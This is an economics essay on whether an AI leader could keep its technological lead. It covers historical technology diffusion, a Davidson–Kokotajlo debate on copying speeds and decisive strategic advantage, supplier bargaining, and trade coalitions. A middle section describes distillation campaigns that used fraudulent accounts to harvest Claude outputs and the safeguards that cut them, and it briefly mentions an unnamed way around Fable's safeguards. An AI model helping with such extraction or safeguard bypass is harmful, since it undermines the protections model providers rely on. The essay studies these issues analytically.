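
### Evidence from Britain, research spending and China

Britain tried to stop skilled workers from leaving long before it tried to stop machinery exports. From 1719 it punished anyone who recruited them for foreign employers, and by 1750 the penalty was a year in prison and a £500 fine for each worker recruited. Parliament banned exports of cotton machinery in 1774.

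British textile technology spread abroad despite restrictions on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771. The merchant Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had a similar mill running near Düsseldorf by 1784, and Samuel Slater, a former apprentice from Derbyshire, worked from memory to start one in Rhode Island in 1790. David Landes estimates in *The Unbound Prometheus* (1969) that at least 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent by 1825. Parliament legalized their emigration in 1824 and ended the restrictions on machinery in 1843.

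But other countries that got the machines did not quickly build industries as large as Britain's. American mills had 31,000 spindles at the end of 1809, by Treasury Secretary Albert Gallatin's count, while a survey in 1811 found more than four million in Britain. The bans may also have caused part of the 13-year delay in Germany and the 19-year delay in the United States. Thirteen years was too short for Britain to leave Germany behind for good, but a leader whose output doubled every year would grow about 8,000-fold in that time.

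*International R&D Spillovers* (Coe and Helpman, 1995) studied 22 countries from 1971 to 1990 and found higher productivity in those that imported more from partners that had done a lot of research. It estimated that about a quarter of the benefit of research in the seven largest economies went to their trading partners. *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-Related?* (Keller, 1998) repeated the analysis with trading partners assigned at random, and the results were about as strong. Research clearly benefits other countries, but imports may not be the main reason. If they aren't, a leader that stopped trading would still lose much of its advantage through journals, patents and emigrants.

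China made technology transfer a condition of access to its market. In 2004 the Japanese company Kawasaki and its partners agreed to supply 60 high-speed trains. They delivered three complete and six as kits, and a Chinese company built the other 51 with Kawasaki's technology. By 2010 that company was making a faster train of its own, and Chinese manufacturers soon competed with Kawasaki abroad. Such demands were still common in 2017. In a survey by the US-China Business Council that year, 19% of companies said someone in China had asked them to transfer technology in the past year.

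The results in the car industry were less impressive. For decades, foreign carmakers had to form joint ventures with Chinese companies. In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2020) found that the Chinese partners' own cars improved in the areas where the foreign partner was strong, partly because workers and parts suppliers moved between them. Yet some of the most successful Chinese carmakers, such as BYD and Geely, developed largely outside these ventures.

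### When selling widens the gap

Suppose that a leader's output would grow *a* percentage points a year faster than everyone else's if nobody could copy it, and that copying lets the others make up *d<sub>0</sub>* points a year even if the leader sells them nothing. Selling abroad adds *r* points to the leader's growth, because it can invest the revenue. It also raises the others' catch-up rate to *d<sub>1</sub>*, which includes what they gain from using the product as well as from copying it. The leader's output then grows relative to everyone else's at these rates:

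*without selling: a − d<sub>0</sub>*

*with selling: a + r − d<sub>1</sub>*

Selling therefore helps the leader pull ahead only if *r* is larger than *d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>0</sub>*. The table compares two products for a leader that starts with a quarter of world output. In both cases *a* is 10, *d<sub>0</sub>* is 4 and *r* is 3.

| | Hard to copy | Easy to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Others' catch-up rate if the leader sells (*d<sub>1</sub>*) | 5 points | 9 points |
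| Rise in catch-up rate (*d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>0</sub>*) | 1 point | 5 points |
| Leader's share after ten years without selling | 38% | 38% |
| Leader's share after ten years with selling | 43% | 33% |

Either way, ten years of sales make the leader's output 35% higher than it would have been without them. If the product is easy to copy, the leader is richer but has a smaller share of the world economy. A government should therefore allow that sale only if it cares more about prosperity than about outgrowing the rest of the world.

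TSMC's chips are hard to copy because a customer who takes one apart can see the layers of wiring but not the thousands of process settings that produced them. TSMC uses the revenue from selling chips to build its next factory. Kawasaki's trains were easier to copy because the contract included the know-how.

As the leader grows, foreign revenue becomes small compared with its home economy, so *r* falls towards zero, while each sale may reveal as much as before. Secrecy therefore costs the most at the start, when AI developers still depend on worldwide revenue. Hanson's warning that a secretive project gives up the income it needs to grow applies mainly to this period.

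Companies also have weaker reasons for secrecy than their country does. Imagine five American AI companies. Each can earn $10 billion by selling abroad, but its sales help foreign rivals enough to cost the five companies $30 billion in total, or $6 billion each. Any one company gains $4 billion by selling, whatever the others do. If all five sell, each earns $10 billion but loses $30 billion, so they would all be better off if the government stopped the sales.

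### How fast would followers copy?

Davidson expects a lot of technology to spread abroad because AI labour would be most valuable when combined with foreign factories and workers. In his example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to build new robots using Germany's existing factories and machines. The robots would then be in Germany, where Germans could study them. If several American companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. A single American company could charge much more and would have a stronger reason to stop its AI from helping customers copy American products.

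Davidson also thinks small disclosures can be enough to erode a technological lead. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, with a graph showing that its results improved as it used more computing power. Davidson believes the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

Kokotajlo, who disputed this in comments on the essay, accepts that companies would sell their technology abroad but objects that copying it takes time. Engineers have to take a new product apart, work out how the maker produced it and set up production themselves. If AI makes the leader's progress 100 times as fast but the engineers are still human, the copies will arrive far too late.

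Davidson replied that AI could speed up copying too. A copier starts with more clues than an inventor, so he saw no reason why AI should help the copier less. The disagreement turned out to be mostly about which AI the copier has. Suppose that copying a product takes a year today, and that the leader's progress is 100 times as fast as now:

| How much AI speeds up copying | Time to copy | Leader's progress in that time, at today's pace |
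|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 year | 100 years |
| 10-fold | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 100-fold | 4 days | 1 year |

Kokotajlo had imagined human copiers (the top row), while Davidson had imagined copiers with AI as good as the leader's (the bottom row). Kokotajlo argued that followers six months behind would fall somewhere in between, and that by the time they could make a product, it would probably be obsolete.

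Something similar happened at human speed in the 1940s. Three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Union in 1944, and Stalin ordered an exact copy the following June. The copy flew in May 1947, less than two years after the order. Seven months later, Boeing flew the B-47, a much faster jet bomber.

Davidson conceded that reverse engineering could be too slow if AI software improved very rapidly. He estimated that a six-month lead might then be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he doubted that followers would be stuck with inferior AI for long. Competing American companies might sell their latest models to German firms, which could use them for reverse engineering. Software progress must also eventually slow, and other countries will then get AI about as good as the leader's. They may still have years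 to catch up while everyone builds factories. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have built so much by then that it could cut the others off.

Kokotajlo and Davidson agreed that spying would decline as AI replaced human staff. Davidson thought this would make little difference, because selling and publishing already spread more technology than spies do. Kokotajlo's case is therefore strongest if one company or country has far better AI than anyone else and does not sell its best systems. Davidson's case is more convincing if several companies sell similar models, as they do now.

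### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo found a serious flaw in an earlier version of his argument, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). That version assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He reasoned that a country 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, so a lead of four months to three years would be enough with AI. An AI project might keep secrets for that long, since leaks would not become 10 to 100 times as frequent. The Soviet Union, for example, had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at over 30%.

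*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that the mistake was to treat a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time. Suppose each project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold, the others need less than four months to find the same 300 ideas. The leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

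Whether the leader keeps its lead in time depends on where its ideas come from. If every project relies only on its own discoveries, the lead stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that speed up one after the other on a motorway slip road. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the lead in time shrinks greatly, as though a strong wind were pushing both cars.

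This correction weakens the case for a small project more than the case for a country, because a project that makes a hundredth of the world's discoveries relies far more on everyone else's than a country that makes most of them. Paul Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had started from, also accepted that a major power might pull ahead, though not a smaller organization such as a company. Kokotajlo suggested that a company with 30% of the important research at the start might be large enough to do so.

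The same correction applies to the six-month lead in the later exchange with Davidson. If most progress came from shared ideas and everyone sped up 100-fold, a lead that is six months today would shrink to about two days. It would stay at six months only if each developer's own AI made nearly all the discoveries the developer used, and no rival could learn them from its products.

### Distillation

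Competitors can learn a good deal from an AI company's products. In *distillation*, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

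In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers from further campaigns, which it attributed to seven laboratories based in China. Its totals cover periods of different lengths, so the last column converts them to a daily average.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
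| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it is not a neutral source. But OpenAI has made similar accusations against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Three American government agencies also named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop.

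China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. A former head of a Chinese AI research institute told the state-run newspaper Global Times that distillation is standard industry practice and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

The number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February accusations, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. It describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges at that time as negligible. It also argues that distillation is probably not crucial, because the best models now learn largely by reinforcement learning, practising on tasks and learning from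 their own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace.

That assessment came before the larger campaigns. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic also reports that, in its own experiments, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected were enough to improve a model significantly. ByteDance's founder, by contrast, forbade researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). Distillation therefore seems to help, but a large company can build competitive models without it.

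Distillation is also an exception to Kokotajlo's claim that leaks happen at human speed, because it doesn't require taking a product apart or recruiting an engineer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security, although the United States has about five times as much high-end computing power as China. How much such a lead matters depends on how fast the economy grows. A seven-month lead means a 1.5-fold difference in output if output doubles every year, and a 128-fold difference if it doubles every month.

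A seller can reduce what it gives away without leaving the market. In October, Anthropic said its new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data in early results, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Some customers had to update their software, and the safeguards might block some harmless requests, though fewer than 0.1%. In the formula, this lowers *d<sub>1</sub>* and hardly affects *r*. Distillers will probably adapt, however, and according to Interconnects, it is almost impossible to stop them completely while a model is on sale. Restrictions on chips are likely to be much more effective, it argues, because smuggling tens of thousands of chips is harder than opening accounts.

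### Restricted releases and a foreign ban

The most reliable way to protect a technological lead is not to sell the technology. Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos models only to selected users, mainly because they can find and exploit security flaws. It reported in September that it had seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, while its publicly available models attracted hundreds of millions of suspicious requests. Restricting access does not guarantee secrecy, though. In April, Security Management reported that Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos.

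A company can also sell a model but limit what it will help with. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden restrictions on some uses in AI research. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Willison (2026), and it stopped hiding them after researchers objected. Restrictions on hacking worked better against one distiller, Zhipu, which tried to learn cyber skills from Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. The switch supports Davidson's point about competition, since one company's precautions achieve little if a customer can get something similar elsewhere.

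Governments can restrict all sellers at once, and the United States has tried this on a single company. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company complied by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the department later lifted the controls and that access began to return on July 1.

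The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The order was therefore not meant to protect an economic lead, but it shows how hard it would be to cut foreigners off from a widely used AI model at short notice. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. With such checks, a government could impose a second ban without shutting out its own citizens.

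### What secrecy costs

Anthropic did not estimate how much the June order cost it. At its average second-quarter rate, revenue from all its models would have been about $2.3 billion over the 18 days from June 13 to June 30. The loss was probably a small part of that, because its other models stayed on sale and many customers could switch to them.

Two earlier restrictions had clearer costs. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was then $1.4 billion a quarter, so a loss of $200 million a year would have been about 4% of its sales. Nvidia lost more when the United States stopped it from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales the next quarter, or 15%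 of what it would otherwise have sold, and it wrote off $4.5 billion, largely for chips and orders it could no longer use.

Both companies kept growing quickly, which suggests that a leader can exclude one rival and still grow quickly. Excluding every foreign customer would cost Anthropic over a quarter of its revenue.

Keeping the best models entirely internal would cost the developer even more, since it would also give up domestic sales. In 2019 Kokotajlo imagined leading AI companies that "go quiet", keep their discoveries to themselves and live on money from investors or governments for several years. Interconnects notes that a developer worried about distillation could offer its best models only within its own products, but doubts that any leading company would risk giving up sales to outside software developers.

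A cheaper policy is to use the best model internally and sell the second best, which Kokotajlo expects a company with a large lead to do. If the model on sale is six months older, even a perfect copy leaves the copier six months behind. The developer can still use its best model for research and loses only the extra revenue from selling that model. That loss could be large if a competitor sells its own best model, because customers could then buy a better model elsewhere.

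## Bargaining between the leader and its suppliers

A leader that keeps its own technology secret must still buy the foreign machines and materials it needs, and the price depends largely on what each side could do without a deal.

### How replacement time affects the price

Suppose a foreign part adds 100 a year to the leader's output, and the leader would need T years to develop its own version. Without a deal, the leader loses 100 × T in total. For simplicity, assume that the part costs nothing to make. If both sides bargain equally well, they split the gain from trading, and the leader pays:

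*total payment = (leader's loss without a deal + supplier's income from its next-best buyer) ÷ 2*

| Replacement time | Leader's loss without a deal | Payment if the supplier has no other buyer | Payment if a rival offers 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,000 | 500 | 650 |
| 4 years | 400 | 200 | 350 |
| 1 year | 100 | 50 | No deal, because the rival pays more |

Automation weakens a supplier's bargaining power even while the leader still buys from it. Suppose the leader would lose 50 units of income for each year it went without the supplier's product. If replacing the product takes ten years, the leader would pay up to 500 to avoid that loss. If automation cuts the time to one year, it would pay only up to 50, and a supplier with no other buyer has to accept the lower price. The leader may never need to build a replacement, as long as the supplier believes that it could.

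Faster growth strengthens suppliers by making their parts more valuable. If the part adds 1,000 a year by the time replacement takes only one year, a supplier with no other buyer can still charge 500. Automation therefore weakens suppliers only if it shortens the replacement time by a larger factor than it raises the value of the part.

In the comments on the Forethought essay, Davidson argued that ASML could wait six months and work with the second-placed AI developer rather than the leader. Kokotajlo thought a company with far better AI than anyone else could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch. Davidson replied that ASML had built its factories with many years of its suppliers' output, so even a very capable AI would need months to replicate them. He also doubted that hackers could steal ASML's secrets, which are on offline computers or in people's heads. But he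 accepted that ASML would lose its alternative buyer if the leader could stop anyone else from developing similar AI for years, perhaps by sabotage.

### Chokepoints

Governments can also use their firms' bargaining power for political ends. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that finance, communications and production tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because new users join the network that others already use. A hub is then hard to replace, since many users would have to leave together.

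A government with authority over a hub, and with suitable laws and agencies, can exploit it in two ways. It can read the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, or it can cut others off, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. The United States and its allies can do both with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. The United States can also collect information from the internet, but it has no legal means of making companies cut another country off from it.

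In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines this kind of power as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network. It differs from the power of a large market, and an AI leader could have both. If much of the world used its models, the leader could learn from what foreign customers asked and threaten to switch the models off.

How much a country can gain by threatening to stop trade depends on how much it would lose if trade stopped. In *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, Kranz (2026) models a country that threatens to stop trading unless another makes a concession. The concession equals half the amount by which the target's losses would exceed those of the country making the threat. If the target would lose 20 and the other country 8, the target concedes 6. If the target's public would tolerate the first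 12 of its losses rather than give in, the remaining 8 only equals the other country's loss, so the target concedes nothing.

In 2025, the United States and China used export controls as leverage against each other. In late September, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later, China announced rare-earth controls that also covered products made abroad. Global Rift notes that the United States had long used this method for semiconductors. President Trump and President Xi met on October 30, and both governments then suspended their new rules for a year. The United States also cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% to 10%.

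China thus gained something from the deal, but American controls on chipmaking tools and the most advanced AI chips stayed in place. This fits Kranz's model if each side expected to lose heavily from a halt in trade. Farrell told the *New York Times* that the two countries were "in a much more delicate stage of mutual interdependence". The episode also supports Farrell and Newman's point about institutions, because China dominated rare earths for decades before it passed a general export-control law in 2020. They had expected most hubs to be in advanced industrial economies, above all the United States, but rare-earth refining is an important exception.

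China can still threaten to impose new rare earth controls. In November 2026, it extended its suspension of them by only two months while it negotiated a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). Short extensions let China renew the threat at each round of talks. But each threat also gives the United States another reason to build refineries, which would shorten the time needed to replace Chinese supplies and weaken the next threat.

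### Policies to secure supply

A buyer can weaken a supplier's threats by stockpiling, finding a second supplier or paying for production at home. In Kranz's model, it may also be able to do so by making the supplier depend on the buyer's market. Imports from a rival can then make the buyer safer, provided the rival would lose more than the buyer if trade stopped.

Kranz also proposes a market in import certificates. Importers would need a certificate for each unit they import, and exporters would earn one for each unit they export, which they could sell to importers. Suppose a country uses 100 chips a year and wants to make at least 80. Its government auctions 20 extra certificates, so imports can exceed exports by at most 20. If a foreign government subsidized its chipmakers to undercut domestic ones, the price of certificates would rise and cancel the advantage.

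Certificate prices adjust automatically, so the certificate scheme might work better than fixed tariffs if AI changed production costs quickly. Kranz acknowledges that the scheme probably conflicts with World Trade Organization rules. It would also work badly for a single small industry such as rare earths, where a dominant domestic producer could restrict its output to raise the certificate price.

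The guarantee works only if the country could meet its target without imports. A country with no lithography industry cannot create one by limiting imports of lithography machines. It would have to pay for years of development and keep buying from ASML in the meantime.

### What countries without frontier AI could hold

Most countries will never have frontier AI, meaning models about as good as the best in the world. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considers how they could avoid becoming irrelevant. He expects that they would still grow richer but that their exports would buy a shrinking share of a much larger world economy.

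Leicht thinks governments would make matters worse if they built their own AI and protected it from American competition, as they may be tempted to do. Firms that had to use a weaker model would fall behind their foreign competitors and soon need protection themselves. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries successfully, but their economies were growing faster than the outside world, and he doubts that Europe's would. A country with second-best AI would also have little to offer a leader that already had better AI.

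One proposal is for supplier countries to hold on to what stays scarce when intelligence is cheap. Some of these scarce things are needed to make AI, such as lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and chips. The rest are needed to turn AI's ideas into products. An AI may design a drug, for example, but somebody has to test it on patients and build the plant that makes it. Germany, Italy and Japan have experienced manufacturers, and India has a large biotechnology industry.

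Leicht gave more detailed advice in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours in June 2026:

- **Screen foreign buyers.** A family that owns a specialized factory might gladly sell it for a few billion dollars without realizing how much AI could add to its value.
- **Make factories easy for AI to work with.** They need sensors that report results, equipment that workers can rearrange quickly, and rules that let the factory share its data with American developers.
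- **Exchange computing power for access.** A country that can get a gigawatt data centre running within one to two years could ask an AI company for the same models that its American customers get.

He prefers deals with companies to deals with the American government. Negotiations over a technology agreement with Britain ran into trouble after the United States brought food standards into the talks. A company with a data centre abroad would also have a reason to lobby against export bans.

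Leicht has doubts about his own strategy. The United States would suffer much less from cutting off a supplier than the supplier would from cutting off the United States. It also has a reason to reindustrialize, and American companies may rebuild foreign factories at home if those factories are hard to work with. He accepts that no supplier's position is permanent, and values these assets because they give a country time and money to find its next one. He sees no good answer if AI eventually does every job.

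The assets on his list differ greatly in how long they would protect their owners. A leader might need three to ten years to replace ASML, but only about two to build an ordinary factory. Drug trials can take years wherever they happen, but the United States has enough patients to run most of its own. ASML therefore gives the Netherlands a much stronger position than that of a country that mainly offers skilled manufacturing, and full automation would weaken the manufacturing country first.

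### Coalitions of suppliers

Suppliers could demand more if they bargained together. Suppose the leader would lose 1,000 without a magnet that any of five countries could supply in full. If the five sell as a group and split the gain evenly with the leader, they get 500, or 100 each. But if four refuse to sell, the fifth can collect the whole 500. Each is therefore tempted to break from the group and sell alone, and if they all compete, the price falls towards the cost of production.

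The Dutch government could embargo extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on its own because no other producer could supply them, whereas an embargo on magnets or ore needs nearly every producer to take part. But the United States could retaliate by withholding the light sources that ASML makes in San Diego, so neither government could carry out its threat without serious losses of its own.

The other countries could also trade among themselves and exclude the leader. This is a serious threat until the leader produces more than half of world output. After that, Davidson argues in the Forethought essay, the leader could do without their trade, and could accept only deals that let it keep pulling ahead. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country with a large enough head start in AI could outgrow everyone else, unless it faced a very strong trade embargo or a military attack. Suppliers would therefore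 gain most from acting together early, when the danger may still seem remote.

Leicht's most ambitious proposal would be hard to carry out. It calls for a coalition of the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea to build a frontier model, which he estimates would cost about $500 billion over four years, or roughly 0.4% of their combined output. A six-month delay would add at least $100 billion. The coalition would need about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, which the United States could refuse to sell. The coalition could respond by limiting supplies of lithography machines and memory.

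He considers such a project the only reliable protection if access to frontier AI matters as much as he fears, but he doesn't expect it to happen. Britain, Japan and South Korea still have good relations with the United States and might prefer their own deals. To discourage defection, he would make every member pay its full share on the first day, with no refunds.

### Would a winning bloc hold together?

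A bloc that tried to outgrow everyone else would have a similar problem. In Davidson's example, 100 people have equal shares of output, and 51 of them exclude the other 49. Then 26 of those 51 exclude the other 25. If this continued for as long as a majority could exclude a minority, only two people would be left.

Davidson gives four reasons why the bloc might form anyway. The two he finds most convincing are a shared ideology and a single national government. He also suggests that members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do, or that AI might help them make promises they could not later break. But he thinks many Americans would dislike shutting other democracies out of trade, so a shared ideology is more likely to unite democracies against authoritarian countries than to help the United States outgrow everyone else.

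Foresight might not protect the people excluded first. Suppose a majority can exclude anyone, and everyone gains from each exclusion they survive. Two people are safe from each other because neither has a majority. Among three, two can exclude the third. Among four, excluding anyone takes three people, and one of those three would be excluded next, so that person refuses. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are stable. Out of 100 people, 64 could therefore exclude the other 36 and stop there.

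This depends on equal shares, but the United States might produce more than half of an alliance's output. Its allies would then need a promise that the United States could not break. They might get some protection if each kept control of a different stage of chipmaking, but only until the United States could replace those stages quickly.

### Owning a factory and hosting it

A leader's firms might own much of the production abroad. Davidson expects American AI to direct German factories. What those factories produce would count as German output in the statistics, and he pointed out in the comments that Germany could tax it.

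Suppose an American company owns a German factory whose output is worth 100 more than its materials, and Germany taxes profits at 30%. In the last column, the factory also pays its owner 60 for the use of AI.

| | Human workers | Robots | Robots and a fee for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to German workers and landowners | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Profit before tax | 40 | 90 | 30 |
| German tax | 12 | 27 | 9 |
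| Total income for Germany | 72 | 37 | 19 |
| Total income for the American owner | 28 | 63 | 81 |
| Counted as German output | 100 | 100 | 40 |

With robots, Germany still has all of the output but little more than a third of the income. The fee for AI also moves most of the measured output to the United States, although the same factory makes the same goods. A leader's share of world output could therefore depend heavily on how its companies set their fees. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's factories and machines.

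Leicht also worries about this loss of income, and estimates that governments could lose half or more of the tax on each unit of revenue that moves from workers to AI, because they tax wages more heavily than profits. He hopes that governments will be able to tax data centres, since companies that rely on AI agents need computers somewhere. A minimum tax rate agreed among allies would limit how far countries could undercut one another to attract data centres.

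A host country also has some power over a factory once it is built. Germany could raise taxes on the factory after the American company had paid for it, much as a carmaker can exploit a supplier that has bought a specialized press tool. The company's best defence is the ability to build elsewhere, so Germany's power would shrink as construction got faster.

Tax revenue is useful only if it can buy what Germany needs. Davidson thought countries with enough money could catch up by buying AI and advanced machinery. Kokotajlo replied that a leader that was far ahead would refuse to sell anything that might let its customers compete.
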